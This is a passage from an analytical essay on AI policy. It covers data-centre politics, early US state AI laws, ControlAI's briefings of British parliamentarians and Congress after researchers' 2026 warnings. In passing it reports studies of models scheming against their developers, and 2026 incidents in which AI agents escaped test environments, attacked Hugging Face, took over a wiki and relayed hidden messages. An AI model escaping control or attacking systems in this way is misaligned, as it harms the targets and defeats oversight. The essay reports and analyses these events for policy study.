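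But a company can deal with most local objections without making its AI any safer. It can pay for its own power supply, use less water or build in another state. Legislators can help, and Bernard notes that many newer incentive bills aim to reduce the harm from data centres, for example by encouraging nuclear power. Once residents have what they want, the sponsor has less reason to stay interested in the industry.

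AI risk also lacks the local connection that makes newspaper coverage matter to a legislator. If developers lost control of an AI system, the harm could reach every district, so local reporters have no special reason to ask their own representative about it. Warnings about such a loss of control are usually national news, as they were when AI researchers went public with theirs in September 2026.

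This evidence suggests that local news coverage is more effective at prompting legislators to regulate data centres than to consider AI risk. It may still help AI researchers find some useful contacts. A state senator who has spent a year working on electricity demand will probably know which companies are building the largest systems, and may be more willing than most colleagues to hear what those systems can do.

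## The first state AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

Several years before residents began campaigning against data centres, a few state legislatures passed laws on particular uses of AI, such as scoring defendants or screening job applicants. Neither party had a settled position on these uses, so witnesses and lobbyists had more room than usual to influence the laws.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), two of whom had run the 2021 email trial, studied these laws and surveyed state legislators about AI in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They counted 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, most of which promoted the technology or ordered a study of it. Six regulated it, and they examined five: two from Illinois, two from Colorado and one from Idaho. They left out the sixth, an Alabama law on facial recognition, because they could not get enough of its records.

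### Which sources legislators ranked highest

The researchers emailed their questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of just under 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of respondents but 54 percent of all state legislators. Those who answered were probably also more interested in AI than those who did not.

Respondents ranked seven sources by how important it is for policymakers to listen to them on AI: private companies, academic researchers and think tanks, advocacy groups, the public, the media, the federal government, and international bodies such as the United Nations. The parties differed most over companies. Republicans ranked them a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, which is probably one or two places on the list. Republicans also ranked the public higher, while Democrats ranked academics and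 international bodies higher.

Democrats ranked academics second on average, and Republicans ranked them third. The two parties agreed on narrower questions, ranking academics second on the ethical and social effects of AI and third on national security and economic competitiveness. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academics could therefore help the parties agree on specific questions.

That relies heavily on a small difference. The gap between the parties over academics on the general question was only about a third of a standard deviation, and a survey of roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans could easily miss a gap that size. Respondents ranked the sources against each other, so Republicans may have placed academics lower only because they placed companies higher. The academic category also combined university researchers with think tanks, many of which clearly lean left or right.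 Since the parties in Washington mostly cite different research, a Democrat and a Republican who both ranked academics second may have had different experts in mind.

The legislators were also saying whom policymakers should listen to, and actual practice may differ. When Kirshenbaum asked congressional staff where they look for information, academic scientists ranked eighth out of ten.

The parties agreed more about AI's risks than about how the government should respond. Seventy-three percent of all respondents considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65 percent wanted to start regulating now. The parties did not differ significantly on either question. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred the government to monitor AI and offer incentives.

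### Idaho's law on scoring defendants

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law on pretrial risk assessment tools. These tools estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released, and judges can use these estimates when they set bail. Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative, took up the subject after hearing news reports that the tools could be biased, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*.

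The news organisation ProPublica published the best-known report of this kind in 2016. The report found that a tool called COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants in Florida as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones, as KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* recounts. But Chaney said that no county in Idaho used COMPAS, according to MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*. Idaho's legislators could therefore treat the finding as a warning about what might go wrong, but not as evidence of whether anything had gone wrong in Idaho.

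Chaney's bill, which a Democratic senator cosponsored, banned any tool that testing had not shown to be free of bias. It also opened the tools' data and methods to the public, even if the developer considered them trade secrets.

Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, presents the bill as a product of research. He drew on an article by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler about developers who used trade secrecy to stop defendants from examining their software. He also cites a Kentucky study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that a risk tool had barely reduced the number of people in jail. He does not mention the bail industry, but Jacobson and colleagues found that Jeff Clayton, head of the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting and amending the bill. The coalition represents bail bond insurers, which lose business when courts release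 people without bail. According to Chaney, a movement that included Idaho's supreme court wanted to replace the constitutional right to bail with a system based on risk scores.

Both accounts can be true. Chaney had his own reasons for disliking the tools, so Clayton's work on the bill looks like the help to existing allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. Clayton made much the same case in *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (JURIST, 2019) and cited what appears to be the same Kentucky study.

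The bail industry's interest did affect which evidence it presented. JURIST corrected Clayton's article after publication, removing a suggestion that the institute behind a study favourable to one tool was not a legitimate research institution and noting that researchers had tested more tools for racial bias than he had said. Neither Clayton's article nor Chaney's mentions New Jersey, where the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 20 percent in 2017, the first year of a reform that relied on a risk tool. New Jersey also cut its use of cash bail that year, so the tool may not have caused the fall, but a legislator would have wanted to know about the result.

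At the House committee hearing in February 2019, supporters of the bill stressed racial bias. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, said that biased algorithms were a theoretical problem, whereas the existing bail system already treated people unfairly. The defence lawyers opposed the bill although it was meant to protect defendants, and the bail industry supported it. Chaney told MuckRock that members also got "bogged down" in how anyone would prove that a tool was free of bias.

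Chaney and Clayton then concentrated on transparency. Clayton told the committee to open up the data and let academics work out whether the tools were biased. Michael Ekstrand, a professor at Boise State University, testified that he would like to do this research if he could get the data. His testimony gave members a way to act without deciding that question themselves. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This example from their own state interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill.

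The bill narrowly got out of committee. After members removed the ban on tools not shown to be free of bias, the House passed it by 66 votes to 2, with one Democrat and one Republican against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019). The Idaho Legislature records that the Senate approved it 33 to 0 and the House accepted the final version 60 to 0. Chaney had expected the tools' developers to fight for their trade secrets, but John Arnold, whose organisation Arnold Ventures developed a widely used tool, endorsed the proposal. By the final votes, an established industry supported the bill and few people with money opposed it.

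### Illinois and job interviews

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act the same year. Employers that use AI to analyse recorded job interviews must tell applicants, explain how the system judges them and get their consent. A House committee approved the bill without debate or testimony. The vote was 25 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2019). Three people registered their support at a House hearing, two of them from the Chamber of Commerce.

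Representative Mary Flowers, a Democrat, raised the sharpest objection, arguing that a consent rule would give employers cover for using AI that discriminates, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. The sponsor, Jaime Andrade, replied that employers were already using the technology. The House passed the bill 101 to 3. The industry took notice only after that vote, and the Senate removed a provision on deleting applicants' videos. The Senate passed the amended bill 58 to 0, and the House approved the changes 115 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019).

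Academics seem to have played no part in this. The bill passed easily because it required little of employers, and Jacobson and colleagues suggest that businesses may even have welcomed it as a sign that the state accepted AI in hiring. If so, Flowers had a point, and the near-unanimous votes hid a disagreement about the law's purpose.

The disagreement surfaced in 2021, when Andrade proposed an amendment covering employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants to a state agency. Keith Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", since it involved no fee or certification. Other members thought even this was too great a burden on small businesses.

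The House passed the amendment 112 to 5 and the Senate 43 to 11, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021). Jacobson and colleagues describe an emerging partisan divide, with a small group of Republicans opposed in each chamber. The House was hardly divided, with 96 percent of those voting in favor, so the description fits the Senate better. No senator had voted against the original law. If all 11 opponents of the amendment there were Republicans, they made up more than half of the chamber's 18. The votes don't show whether the opponents objected to the paperwork or to counting applicants by race.

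### Two laws in Colorado

Colorado's 2021 law aimed to stop insurers from using data and algorithms in ways that discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified in favour. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. No academics testified. Members argued about whether insurance had a problem with racial bias, and whether the market or the government should correct it. The bill passed on party lines, with Democrats in favour.

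A year later Colorado passed a law that paused purchases of facial recognition technology by police and public schools, set temporary rules for its use and created a group to work out permanent ones. Six academics spoke or submitted testimony on how well the technology works and whether it is biased. They were the largest group of witnesses, and all six supported the bill.

Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. The technology's users did not join together to support them. The state's association of police chiefs wanted a pause until there were rules, while the director of the Colorado Information Sharing Consortium said that facial recognition could improve public safety under reasonable laws. This time the Republicans split,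 and some who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

A pause on purchases is stricter than a requirement to test and report, so Republicans should have found the facial recognition bill harder to support. Jacobson and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that academic witnesses can reduce partisanship.

### Did the academics make the difference?

Some of the same Republicans voted differently on the two Colorado bills, so a change in the legislature's membership cannot explain the result. But the bills differed in much more than their witnesses. The insurance bill regulated private companies that were united against it, while the facial recognition bill regulated public bodies that disagreed among themselves. Racial discrimination dominated the insurance debate but was one of several concerns about facial recognition. A Republican who dislikes both business regulation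 and government surveillance would have voted against the insurance bill and for the facial recognition bill even without testimony from professors.

Adding the other states does not solve the problem.

| | Whose use of AI | Academic witnesses | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Courts | One | Nearly unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers | None reported | Nearly unanimous |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers | None reported | Some Republicans opposed |
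| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers | None | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and schools | Six | Republicans divided |

Academics appeared at the hearings on the two laws about government use of AI, but the records mention none for the three laws about companies. Any effect of their testimony therefore cannot be separated from the effect of regulating government rather than business. Illinois's first law also shows that a bill that requires very little can pass almost unanimously without academic support.

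Sponsors also influence who testifies. A sponsor who wants votes from the other party may invite professors, drop the most divisive clause and avoid mentioning race, and any of these could win the votes. All six academics in Colorado supported the bill, so the case doesn't show how legislators respond when experts disagree, as they do about AI risk.

Studying only enacted laws creates a further bias. If academics testified for ten bills, and two passed with some Republican support while eight failed on party lines, the study would include only the two that passed. In Colorado, Democrats had enough votes to pass the insurance bill alone, so it became law and entered the study. The same bill would probably have failed in a Republican state. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that debates over enacted laws still show what triggers partisan conflict.

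### How parties voted on AI bills

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied how partisan AI policy was across a wider set of votes, 32 state roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. They divided the bills into those that protected people from misuse of AI and the rest, most of which promoted economic development. On the protective bills, they estimated that Democrats had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes and Republicans an 84 percent chance. They found no consistent party difference on the other bills.

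Most Republicans supported most of the protective bills they voted on, so the party-line vote on Colorado's insurance law was unusual by comparison. But the sample leaves out bills that never reached the floor, and party leaders seldom hold a vote they expect to lose, so the parties probably disagreed by more than 16 points.

Parinandi and colleagues found that members of the committee responsible for a protective bill were more likely than other legislators to vote for it, after accounting for party and ideology. Committee members may have learned something at the hearings that others missed, as Krehbiel's informational theory would predict. They may also have joined the committee because they already cared about its subject.

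Parinandi and colleagues also report that voting on AI became partisan faster than voting on other subjects, and that by 2022 it was more partisan than the average vote. This is weaker evidence, because 32 roll calls over four years is only about eight a year, and one or two bitter fights could change a year's average. The formula printed in the article is a problem as well. It uses the share of each party voting yes and no:

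score = | |Democrats yes − Democrats no| − |Republicans yes − Republicans no| | ÷ 2

If every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, both differences equal 1 and the score is zero, the same as for a unanimous vote. The formula measures only whether one party was more united than the other. The formula may be a misprint, and it does not affect the estimates of 99.8 and 84 percent, which come from a separate analysis of individual votes.

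### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after all five laws had passed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, repeated with 504 officials in spring 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
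| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The gap between the parties on regulation fell from 32 points to 16. Republicans' opinions moved 25 points, far more than any briefing or email moved politicians' opinions in the earlier experiments. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't establish the cause. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, because it gave officials direct experience of AI and put the subject in the news for months, but Hatz and colleagues accept that other events that year may have contributed.

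More officials wanted regulation, but they did not necessarily agree on which kind. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats were more willing to support specific policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe and fair. State legislators had shown much the same pattern a year earlier. General support for regulation can therefore grow in both parties while votes on bills become more partisan.

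Only 30 percent of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 52 percent did not. The survey had no question about whom they would turn to for advice.

### State politics since 2022

According to Hatz and colleagues, state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. That was more than five times as many as in 2022, and 14 became law. New laws covered subjects such as faked images in political advertising and police use of AI.

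Jacobson and colleagues believe that the early period of cooperation is ending, as AI companies lobby more effectively and legislators move from notices and studies to stricter rules. This is plausible, but their survey and case studies stop in 2022. For later years they rely mainly on national opinion polls and changes in federal policy, neither of which shows how state legislators vote. The 260 state legislators who asked Congress in June 2025 not to block state AI laws included members of both parties, which is evidence against their view.

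Later state laws placed more duties on AI developers. The five early laws regulated the courts, employers, insurers, police and schools that used AI, and required little of the companies that built it. In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law on the use of AI in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans, with duties for developers as well as users. In 2025 it postponed the law's start until June 2026 after businesses objected. In September 2025 California required the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

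Laws like California's face different opponents than the early laws did. Clearview AI sent one representative to Colorado and lost, while the largest AI developers can afford lobbyists in every state capital. Supporters may also find it harder to recruit an ally like the bail industry, which already knew Idaho's legislators and stood to lose business if the technology spread. Many established industries buy AI or hope to profit from it, and few would lose customers if a developer did too little testing on a model.

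## Briefing British parliamentarians on AI risk

The early state laws dealt with harms that legislators could easily picture, such as a biased bail score. AI risk is harder to explain because the worst outcomes have not happened and experts disagree about how likely they are. Since late 2024, ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has tried to explain it to British politicians in a series of meetings.

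In Britain, ministers sit in Parliament, usually lead a majority in the House of Commons and control most of the House's time. Other members of the Commons (MPs) and of the unelected House of Lords (peers) can ask questions, hold debates and propose bills, but a bill the government opposes rarely becomes law. A campaign can therefore win over many politicians without changing any law.

### Forty-five minutes and a request

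Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, described them in May 2025 in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Slightly more than a third of the politicians she had met were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 with politicians and 14 with staff alone. About 42 percent involved MPs or their offices, which is roughly 59 of the 650 MPs.

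ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. García Martínez first looked for politicians interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. She followed up repeatedly when they did not answer and ended meetings by asking which colleague might be interested. She gives no figure for how many declined or never replied.

Two ControlAI staff usually gave each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. They showed the politician a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Then they explained why the signatories might be worried. Developers train an AI model on large amounts of data rather than writing its abilities line by line, and they cannot fully explain what it has learned. ControlAI's slogan for this is "grown, not built". The staff also described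 experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which models schemed against their developers' intentions.

At the end they asked the politician to support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, a public statement of three short paragraphs. Supporters note that experts and company heads have called for action on extinction risk, agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

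This wording made signing easier because it attributes the concern about extinction to other people, asks for something the governing Labour Party had already promised, and does not mention a ban. ControlAI wanted much more. When a reader asked about its proposals, García Martínez, who posts on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia (2025), described a licensing system for advanced AI and a regulator that could prohibit superintelligence.

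### What members knew and whom they believed

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the politicians in the first round were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks such as getting help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn. MPs usually have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Some politicians assumed that if an AI system misbehaved, an engineer must have programmed it to, and another said that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

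She found that politicians took the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement more seriously than a bare claim. If she just said that AI could cause human extinction, they would ask how, and she felt that a policy adviser lacked the authority to answer convincingly. Some politicians suspected company heads of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors. She replied that independent scientists were worried too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly.

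That answers the question about motives, but a list of famous signatories does not show what share of experts agree with them. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, described a wider range of views to the Lords in January 2026, contrasting Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who thinks it is a long way off.

García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties. A politician's background, such as a computer science degree or earlier work on environmental agreements, mattered more. She brought newspaper articles, which politicians often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll conducted with ControlAI in which 87 percent of the British public supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Meetings with aides were useful for trying out new arguments, because aides asked more questions and were more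 open about what they had not understood.

Politicians had several reasons to hesitate before speaking publicly. Staffers and MPs who saw an early draft of the campaign statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Signing seemed riskier for the first supporters because they had no colleagues to point to. Members also had to defend the position in their own words, and García Martínez thinks that those who could not remember the argument would avoid the subject. One member interrupted her to ask what a single politician could do about it. Others argued that a government unable to remove videos of suicides from the internet had no hope of controlling AI.

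She also notes that politicians are too polite to call an idea stupid, so these are probably not all the reasons. Someone who privately thought the warning was nonsense could promise to consider it.

### Who signed, and why that is hard to interpret

By May 2025 one in three of the politicians she had met supported the statement. A year later the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. By their count, 48.5 percent of politicians signed after a meeting, excluding those who already supported the campaign.

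The rise from a third to a half could be due to better briefings, but supporters had also begun introducing their colleagues, who were probably more sympathetic than strangers, and AI was in the news more often. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore the invitation. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many would have signed if ControlAI had sent them the statement without a briefing.

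ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, including follow-ups and meetings with staff. Even if every one had been a first meeting with a different politician, a signing rate of 48.5 percent would account for only about 80 signatures. At least 40 or so of the 125 supporters must therefore have signed without a briefing, for instance by email.

García Martínez believes that support spread faster once 40 or 50 politicians had signed, because members saw colleagues they trusted taking part. That would be cue-taking, and the 2025 figures fit her account, since support grew from about 25 politicians in May to more than 100 in December. But gaining roughly another 25 then took five months, so growth did not keep accelerating.

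Emails from constituents seem to have produced few signatures directly. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails through its website, and lgonza and the co-author credit these with only five to ten signatures. The emails may also have made parliamentarians more willing to accept a meeting.

The same assessment ranks the campaign among the fastest of nine British advocacy campaigns, at about 94 politicians a year, but the ranking depends on whether it counts peers as well as MPs. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the two chambers, so it had recruited only about 46 MPs in sixteen months. But the People's Pledge had wealthy backers and a subject voters already cared about, while ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament.

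Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, wrote the assessment, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The assessment discloses this and warns that signatures are not the same as policy and that some politicians might have reached similar views anyway. It still concludes that ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because politicians had made such strong statements only in Britain. But Britain had also hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a government institute to test AI models, so its politicians may have been unusually open to the subject before ControlAI wrote to them.

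ControlAI could have measured much of this itself by emailing the statement to all 650 MPs and offering briefings to a random half. If a fifth of that half accepted, and a third of those who accepted signed because of the meeting, the briefings would have added about 22 signatures among 325 MPs, or nearly 7 percentage points. A trial of that size would probably detect such an effect. It would also separate the effect of the briefing from that of the request, which the randomised tests of lobbying in American state legislatures did not always do.

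### What readers objected to

Most of the comments under García Martínez's first account on LessWrong were admiring, but a few readers raised problems with the strategy. One, writing as CRISPY, argued that if ControlAI could move politicians with fear, company lobbyists could move more of them with positive incentives. García Martínez did not answer, but another reader objected that this would only work if politicians followed whoever reached them first.

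The later figures partly support CRISPY. According to lgonza and the co-author, companies and other supporters of AI had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and late 2025, while ControlAI had about one. This does not show that companies got what they wanted, and ministers have good reasons to meet them. But ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, and ControlAI was mostly meeting people without that power.

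Another reader, summo, thought that politicians could not justify spending time on AI risk unless their constituents demanded it, and called for a campaign aimed at the public. ControlAI has since put more effort into public campaigning, including its email tool, though the emails have produced few signatures so far. A third reader asked why the account did not mention China. García Martínez replied that China does come up in meetings, and that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable.

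A reader, M. Y. Zuo, asked why extinction from AI was more likely than extinction from other threats competing for politicians' attention, such as asteroids or weapons of mass destruction. García Martínez did not reply. Her briefings could persuade a politician that serious people are worried, but an MP deciding whether to prioritise AI or pandemics also needs some idea of how likely each is.

### From the briefing to the House of Lords

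Speeches are better evidence than the campaign's own reports because anyone can check them. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable and thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. Three weeks later Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium, in which he and Baroness Foster thanked the group for its support.

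Parts of the briefings reappeared in these debates. Baroness Foster told peers that developers grow AI systems instead of building them piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had guessed on a podcast that people understand "maybe" 3 percent of how AI systems work. García Martínez recommends both points to other campaigners because they are easy to remember. When Lord Clement-Jones used the 3 percent figure on 29 January, he left out the "maybe", which made the guess sound more like a measurement.

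The speeches show that ControlAI's material reached Parliament, but not that it changed anyone's beliefs. Lord Fairfax said he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, and Lord Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. For them, the campaign looks more like the help for existing allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. Supporters of the statement also had different worries. Baroness Kidron used most of her speech on 8 January to warn about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and said that AI would not escape human control by suddenly becoming clever.

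The moratorium met stronger resistance than the general warning. Lord Tarassenko had spoken to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce one. He preferred to consider a law requiring companies to open their models to the institute. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so countries that stopped might lose to North Korea or a terrorist group.

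Lord Hunt had asked for an international agreement, not for Britain to stop alone, so Lord Markham's objection depends on whether other countries could cheat. Lord Goldsmith had suggested an answer in the earlier debate. The most advanced AI needs specialised chips, which depend on a small supply of machines, and the chips sit in huge data centres that governments can monitor. This approach works only while dangerous systems need that much equipment.

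Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. She declined to say whether there would be new legislation.

### From signatures to a bill

Supporters then tried to change the law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI to draft an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict work leading towards it and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

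Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

| | What it asks for | Recorded support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement | Binding regulation, without details | 125 politicians by May 2026 | No such law by early December 2026 |
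| Amendment, March 2026 | Emergency power to shut down AI systems | 11 cosponsors | Not debated by early May |
| Bill, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence | More than 70 MPs and peers | Government opposed it |

The letter is the most impressive of these results because its signatories supported a specific and controversial ban that the government opposed, which is a much greater commitment than supporting regulation in general. Still, 70 signatories is a small number in a Parliament with 650 MPs and hundreds of peers, and signing a letter does not oblige anyone to stay for a vote.

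### A change of tone in the government

In November the prime minister, Burnham, began to sound more like the campaigners. He told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control. He proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In September the 70 politicians had asked him to use that presidency to seek a treaty, but they wanted a ban on superintelligence, which he did not propose.

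Other events could explain the change. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). This was a focusing event, a sudden and widely noticed event that pushes a subject onto the political agenda. It was one reason a Commons committee wrote to the AI minister in September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a second committee listed the powers the government lacked, including a "power to stop" dangerous AI, and cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments.

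Burnham's own explanation, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), was that he had spoken to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The announcement does not mention ControlAI, but that proves little, since prime ministers seldom credit campaigners and ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over. The briefings may have mattered most because they meant that a group of politicians already understood the subject when the July incident happened. Sobel, for example, was able to introduce a finished bill within two months. But the incident would also have alarmed many politicians whom ControlAI had never met.

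The change of tone did not bring the regulation the 125 supporters had asked for. In 2024 Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI, but on 7 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law because it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

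## The US Congress after AI researchers' public warnings in September 2026

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from an AI company and warned that AI might kill everyone. Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. By early December, Congress had still not passed an AI safety law.

### Before the warnings

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, had been trying to interest Congress in AI risk since the spring. In late April he brought together Chinese and American computer scientists to discuss it. All four panellists agreed that warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Sanders complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in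 the Senate, although one of its AI Insight Forums had covered it in 2023.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face that alarmed British politicians gave Sanders a concrete example of AI's dangers. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reports that the OpenAI models responsible also took over a German wiki for two months. In early September, six research groups said the models had passed messages through at least ten other sites. These new details kept the incident in the news long after OpenAI disclosed it.

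In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies were losing control of AI. He also mentioned a Meta model that had gone online by itself and hacked another company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*. On 3 September he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. The researchers' warnings came five days later, so they did not prompt his proposal, though they may have brought it a larger audience.

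### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares in the company. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees then backed him in public. Among them, Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years.

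Coxon's sentence was about what AI developers believe, and his colleagues' replies are good evidence of that. They are weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because people at one company share much of the same information and often the same outlook. Legislators who had dismissed talk of extinction as marketing had reason to reconsider, but the replies were much less useful for judging how likely extinction is.

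Coxon's loss of shares helps to counter the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, which ControlAI also met in Britain. It is harder to judge how much he gave up, because technology companies usually grant shares over several years and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. The employees who backed him kept their jobs, so they took a different and perhaps smaller risk.

The most senior Democrat on one congressional committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender about Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Although the extreme prediction lost Coxon some credibility with this lawmaker, the lawmaker still thought Congress needed a better understanding of AI and supported a special committee on it, since it would be wasteful for every member's own staff to study the subject at length. Krehbiel's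 informational theory predicts roughly this arrangement.

A dated prediction also risks being treated as false once the date passes. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but people who repeat a warning tend to drop such qualifiers, as Lord Clement-Jones did with Dario Amodei's "maybe". If nothing terrible has happened by 2030, opponents of regulation will probably quote Coxon as proof that the warnings were false.

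### How members responded

Neither chamber was sitting when Coxon posted, so members first responded through social media and comments to reporters. By 11 September dozens of them, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" that would still let AI flourish. Both chambers returned in the week of 14 September for a short session before leaving to campaign until mid-November, according to *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026).

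Dozens of members is a lot for a subject that had seldom interested Congress, but even 60 would be only about one in nine of the 535. A post on X also does not commit a member to supporting any particular law.

Members who wrote formal letters based their case more on the recent hacking than on the risk of extinction. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to the House leaders, urging them to act on "warning shots" before a true catastrophe. In the passages quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), they worry about critical infrastructure and the financial system. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger to computer networks, in a letter obtained by Solender (*AI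 panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

### What set off the alarm

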